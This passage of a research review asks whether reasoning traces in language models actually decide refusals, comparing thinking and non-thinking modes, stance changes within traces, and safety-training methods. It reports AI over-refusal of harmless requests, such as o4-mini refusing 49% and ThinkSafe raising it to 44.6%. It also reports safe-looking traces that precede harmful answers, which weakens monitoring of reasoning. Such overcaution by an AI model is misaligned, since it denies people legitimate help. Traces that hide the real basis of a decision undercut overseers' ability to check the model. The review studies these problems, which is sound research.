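
| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Trace 4 | Continuation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome settled before the trace | 8 of 8 refuse | 8 of 8 refuse | 8 of 8 refuse | 8 of 8 refuse | 0 |
| Outcome settled by the trace's opening | 8 of 8 refuse | 0 of 8 refuse | 8 of 8 refuse | 0 of 8 refuse | 0 |

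In the second row, the first few sentences decide everything, yet the variance is the same as in the first. The full variance of the outcome has two parts, where q̄ is the average of q over the traces:

$$4\,\bar{q}\,(1-\bar{q}) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[4\,q_m(1-q_m)\right] + 4\,\mathrm{Var}_m(q_m)$$

Continuation variance is only the first part. The second part is 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row. In Na's experiment, rewriting the traces changed a guard's verdict on about 5% of messages. This comes closer to measuring the second part, but for labelling rather than refusal.

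If the model answered straight after the cut, the variance could also fail to show that later reasoning had reversed the decision. All eight responses could be refusals at 20% and compliances at 100%, and the variance would be zero at both points.

### Turning thinking off

In the more direct flip test, Ri and colleagues generated 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, then compared the majority decisions. The majority decision was the same in both modes for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

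Thinking affected the outcome for some prompts, in some cases as many as three in ten, but it didn't reduce both over-refusal and harmful compliance in any model. It made Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi more likely to comply, which reduced over-refusal but increased harmful compliance. It had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS. A majority vote can miss smaller shifts, such as a fall from 32 refusals to 17, so the researchers also tried more lenient ways of counting and reached the same conclusion.

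For Qwen3-8B, this agrees with the small rise in unsafe answers that Latif and colleagues measured, and it adds the effect of thinking on harmless requests. A test of only harmful requests would show that thinking makes three of these models worse and GPT-OSS better, while a test of only harmless requests would show the reverse.

### Changes of mind within a trace

In some traces, the model switches between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply. It might write that explaining how to open a locked car could help a thief, then that most people who ask have lost their own keys, and then that it should be careful. Ri and colleagues checked whether these switches affect the response. They sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.6, label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15 and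 34% of traces changed stance at least once.

For each change, they cut the trace just before and just after it and generated 100 responses from each version. If the refusal rate rose from 40% to 80% after the model turned against a request, the effect was 40 percentage points in the expected direction. Depending on the model, 71 to 92% of changes had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters came when at least 95% of responses from before the change already agreed, so the model could write "but this might be dangerous" and still help in nearly every case.

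With 100 responses on each side, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% would not normally be statistically significant, so some of these changes may have had modest effects. The test also covers only passages where the stance changes, so a steady argument in one direction could affect the outcome without being counted.

The remaining changes are good evidence that written reasoning sometimes influences the response in the way it appears to. Of those with a significant effect, 87 to 98% moved the response in the direction the text implied. Ri and colleagues therefore describe real deliberation as rare but present, and propose training that rewards it.

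### Training a model to think about safety

Developers have tried to make traces more useful by training models on examples of careful safety reasoning. In one method, *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model generates its own traces while a steering technique pushes it towards refusing harmful requests, and is then trained on the results. When Ri and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. The traces also contained fewer changes of stance, including fewer that affected the response.

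They interpret this as a shift towards refusing everything, with no gain in judgement. The figures are slightly more favourable than that. Before training, the model refused 13.1% of harmful prompts and 6.0% of harmless ones, a gap of 7.1 points. Afterwards, it refused 69.1% and 44.6%, a gap of 24.5 points. But a lower bar for refusal could account for some or all of the wider gap, because a model that hardly ever refuses will have a small gap however well it can tell the prompts apart.

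The results reported in *ThinkSafe* itself look much better. Its evaluation averages the harmful response rates on three benchmarks with the over-refusal rate on XSTest, and this average fell from 19.57% to 4.50% for Qwen3-8B. Since none of the four rates can be negative, over-refusal on XSTest was at most 18% after training. The Princeton prompts were harder, and the trained model was evidently overcautious on many of the harmless requests among them.

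Other defences add text to the trace while the model is thinking, which helps test whether the first token fixes the outcome. SafeRemind inserts safety reminders where the model seems about to commit itself. For Olmo, it cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 32.5% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 44.9%. For Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance fell only from 86.9% to 80.8%. The Olmo results show that words in the trace can change the outcome for a large share of prompts, even though a probe can predict the usual outcome in advance. Without the reminders, these models apparently seldom write sentences that would change the outcome.

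### Other models and other probes

The Princeton models are mid-sized, and larger ones might make better use of their traces. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) makes the broadest comparison so far, covering 18 models, including five pairs in which one model reasons and a related one does not. In each of three runs, every model received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resembled them. The score is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that refuses everything scores 0.

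| Reasoning model | Score | Related model without reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | DeepSeek V3 | 0.54 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.74 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.43 | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 0.47 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.83 |

DeepSeek R1 was the only reasoning model with a clear advantage. o4-mini refused 96% of harmful requests, which would rank it among the safest models on a test of harmful requests alone, but it also refused 49% of harmless ones. The closest comparison is between the two Qwen3 versions, which the paper describes as one base model with thinking on and off. The thinking version did 6.7 points worse on harmful requests and 15.3 points worse on harmless ones. Size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, although none of these models is among the strongest available in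 late 2026.

The same study sorted 2,844 traces by how they treated the decision. Traces that weighed both sides ended in the right decision on 81% of harmful requests and 81% of harmless ones. Traces that assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious were right on 61% of harmful requests and 97% of harmless ones. The paper calls this second pattern a red flag, but its two rates average 79%, close to the 81% for traces that weighed both sides. The main difference is that the second pattern led to compliance more often. Weighing both sides did not reliably prevent errors, since it preceded 78.6% of those made by the Qwen3 thinking model.

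*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* credits R1's advantage to reinforcement learning, because a model that had only imitated R1's traces scored 0.57. But that model was also much smaller and built on Qwen, so its size or earlier training could explain the gap. The study also tested seven reasoning models with instructions to answer without a trace, but five wrote one anyway. Of the two that complied, one got worse and the other did about as well as before. Two models are too few to show how much the traces contributed.

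*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable view of what happens during a trace. The study used probes on seven reasoning models from three families to estimate the probability of a harmful response at every token. On average, the estimates for safe and harmful responses separated at about the point where the prompt ended and the trace began, and the estimated harm dropped in cases that ended safely. This fits the sharp rise that Ri and colleagues saw at the end of the prompt.

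The curves also contained information that a single reading did not. Where the ordinary probe did badly, with an AUROC below 0.70, using the shape of the curve added 21.7 points on average. This gain may overstate the benefit of using the shape, because the best curve-based classifiers had training data from the new test set, which the ordinary probe lacked. The ordinary probe also scored only 0.307 for one Gemma model, so reversing its predictions would have given 0.693.

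Probe readings at single tokens in the trace were unreliable, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Probes that pooled everything up to the current token averaged an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.72 for probes that read only the last token. The Princeton study also found a dip, with refusals and compliances easy to tell apart at the start and end of the trace but harder in the middle. That dip may reflect noisy readings rather than the model reconsidering its decision. Neither study settles which, because probes only measure what can be predicted from the internal state, and testing what the response depends on requires changing the trace.

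### What an explanation is worth to a reviewer

A reason attached to a flagged post can help a human moderator find something in the post to check, even if the reasoning is post-hoc. But the moderator can't use post-hoc reasoning to learn why the system flagged the post.

The earlier post warned people not to book the dog groomer at 14 Mill Lane. If the trace includes "this is her home, but she also works there", the moderator knows which exception to check and can confirm it in seconds. The sentence is just as useful to the moderator whether or not it produced the verdict. But it may mislead a company that uses it to predict how the system will treat the next post about a home business. The system might have allowed the post because it read like a customer review, and it could then allow a review that reveals somebody's private address. Likewise, if a platform gives a user a reason for removing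 a post, and that reason played no part in the decision, deleting the offending phrase may not get the post accepted.

A trace that looks safe can still come before a harmful response. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found this in 3 to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. Coherence is also an unreliable sign of an unbiased answer. When Pearman and colleagues classified more than 27,000 traces about gender, logically coherent reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before "unknown".

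Another way to judge an explanation is to ask the model to stand by it. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested three Llama models and Ministral 8B on posts from five toxicity datasets. The test had three stages:

1. The model said whether a post was toxic and listed its reasons.
2. It saw its own list and had to say whether those reasons were enough.
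3. If it had called the post toxic, it saw each reason alone and had to say whether that one was sufficient. If it had called the post harmless, it saw the list with one reason missing and had to say whether it needed another.

For the comment "You're a worthless idiot and everyone here hates you", a model might give two reasons for calling it toxic: the insult and the claim that everyone hates the reader. By the standard of Mothilal and colleagues, either reason should be enough, because one toxic element makes a post toxic. A harmless verdict needs all of its reasons, because without one of them the model could miss a problem.

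The models' first lists of reasons were plausible and relevant, but most of the models failed to uphold them. Llama 70B upheld its full list more than 90% of the time. Llama 8B labeled its list sufficient for about 40 to 60% of posts, yet added further reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral labeled its list sufficient only three times across all the datasets. Even Llama 70B scored between 0.06 and 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, when asked whether a single reason was enough.

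This failure may be partly due to the standard. Moderators often combine weak signals, such as a crude word, a named target and a hostile tone, none of which would justify removal on its own, so a model's answer that one of them is insufficient may be correct. Asking whether more reasons are needed could also lead a model to supply some. But these explanations account less well for Ministral's answers and for the many irrelevant replies from the two weakest models, which only repeated that the text was toxic.

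Mothilal and colleagues tested only models, so their results don't show whether such reasons help moderators make better decisions. A fluent argument could save reviewers time or lead them to make a mistake. The risk is greatest when the trace gives reasons for only one side, as in GuardReasoner's training examples. Models also grow more confident in their false alarms, so their confidence doesn't warn reviewers of the error. An experimenter could test whether traces help by showing moderators the same posts with the verdict alone, with the verdict and the trace, and with a trace supporting the wrong verdict, and counting how often they catch the system's errors.
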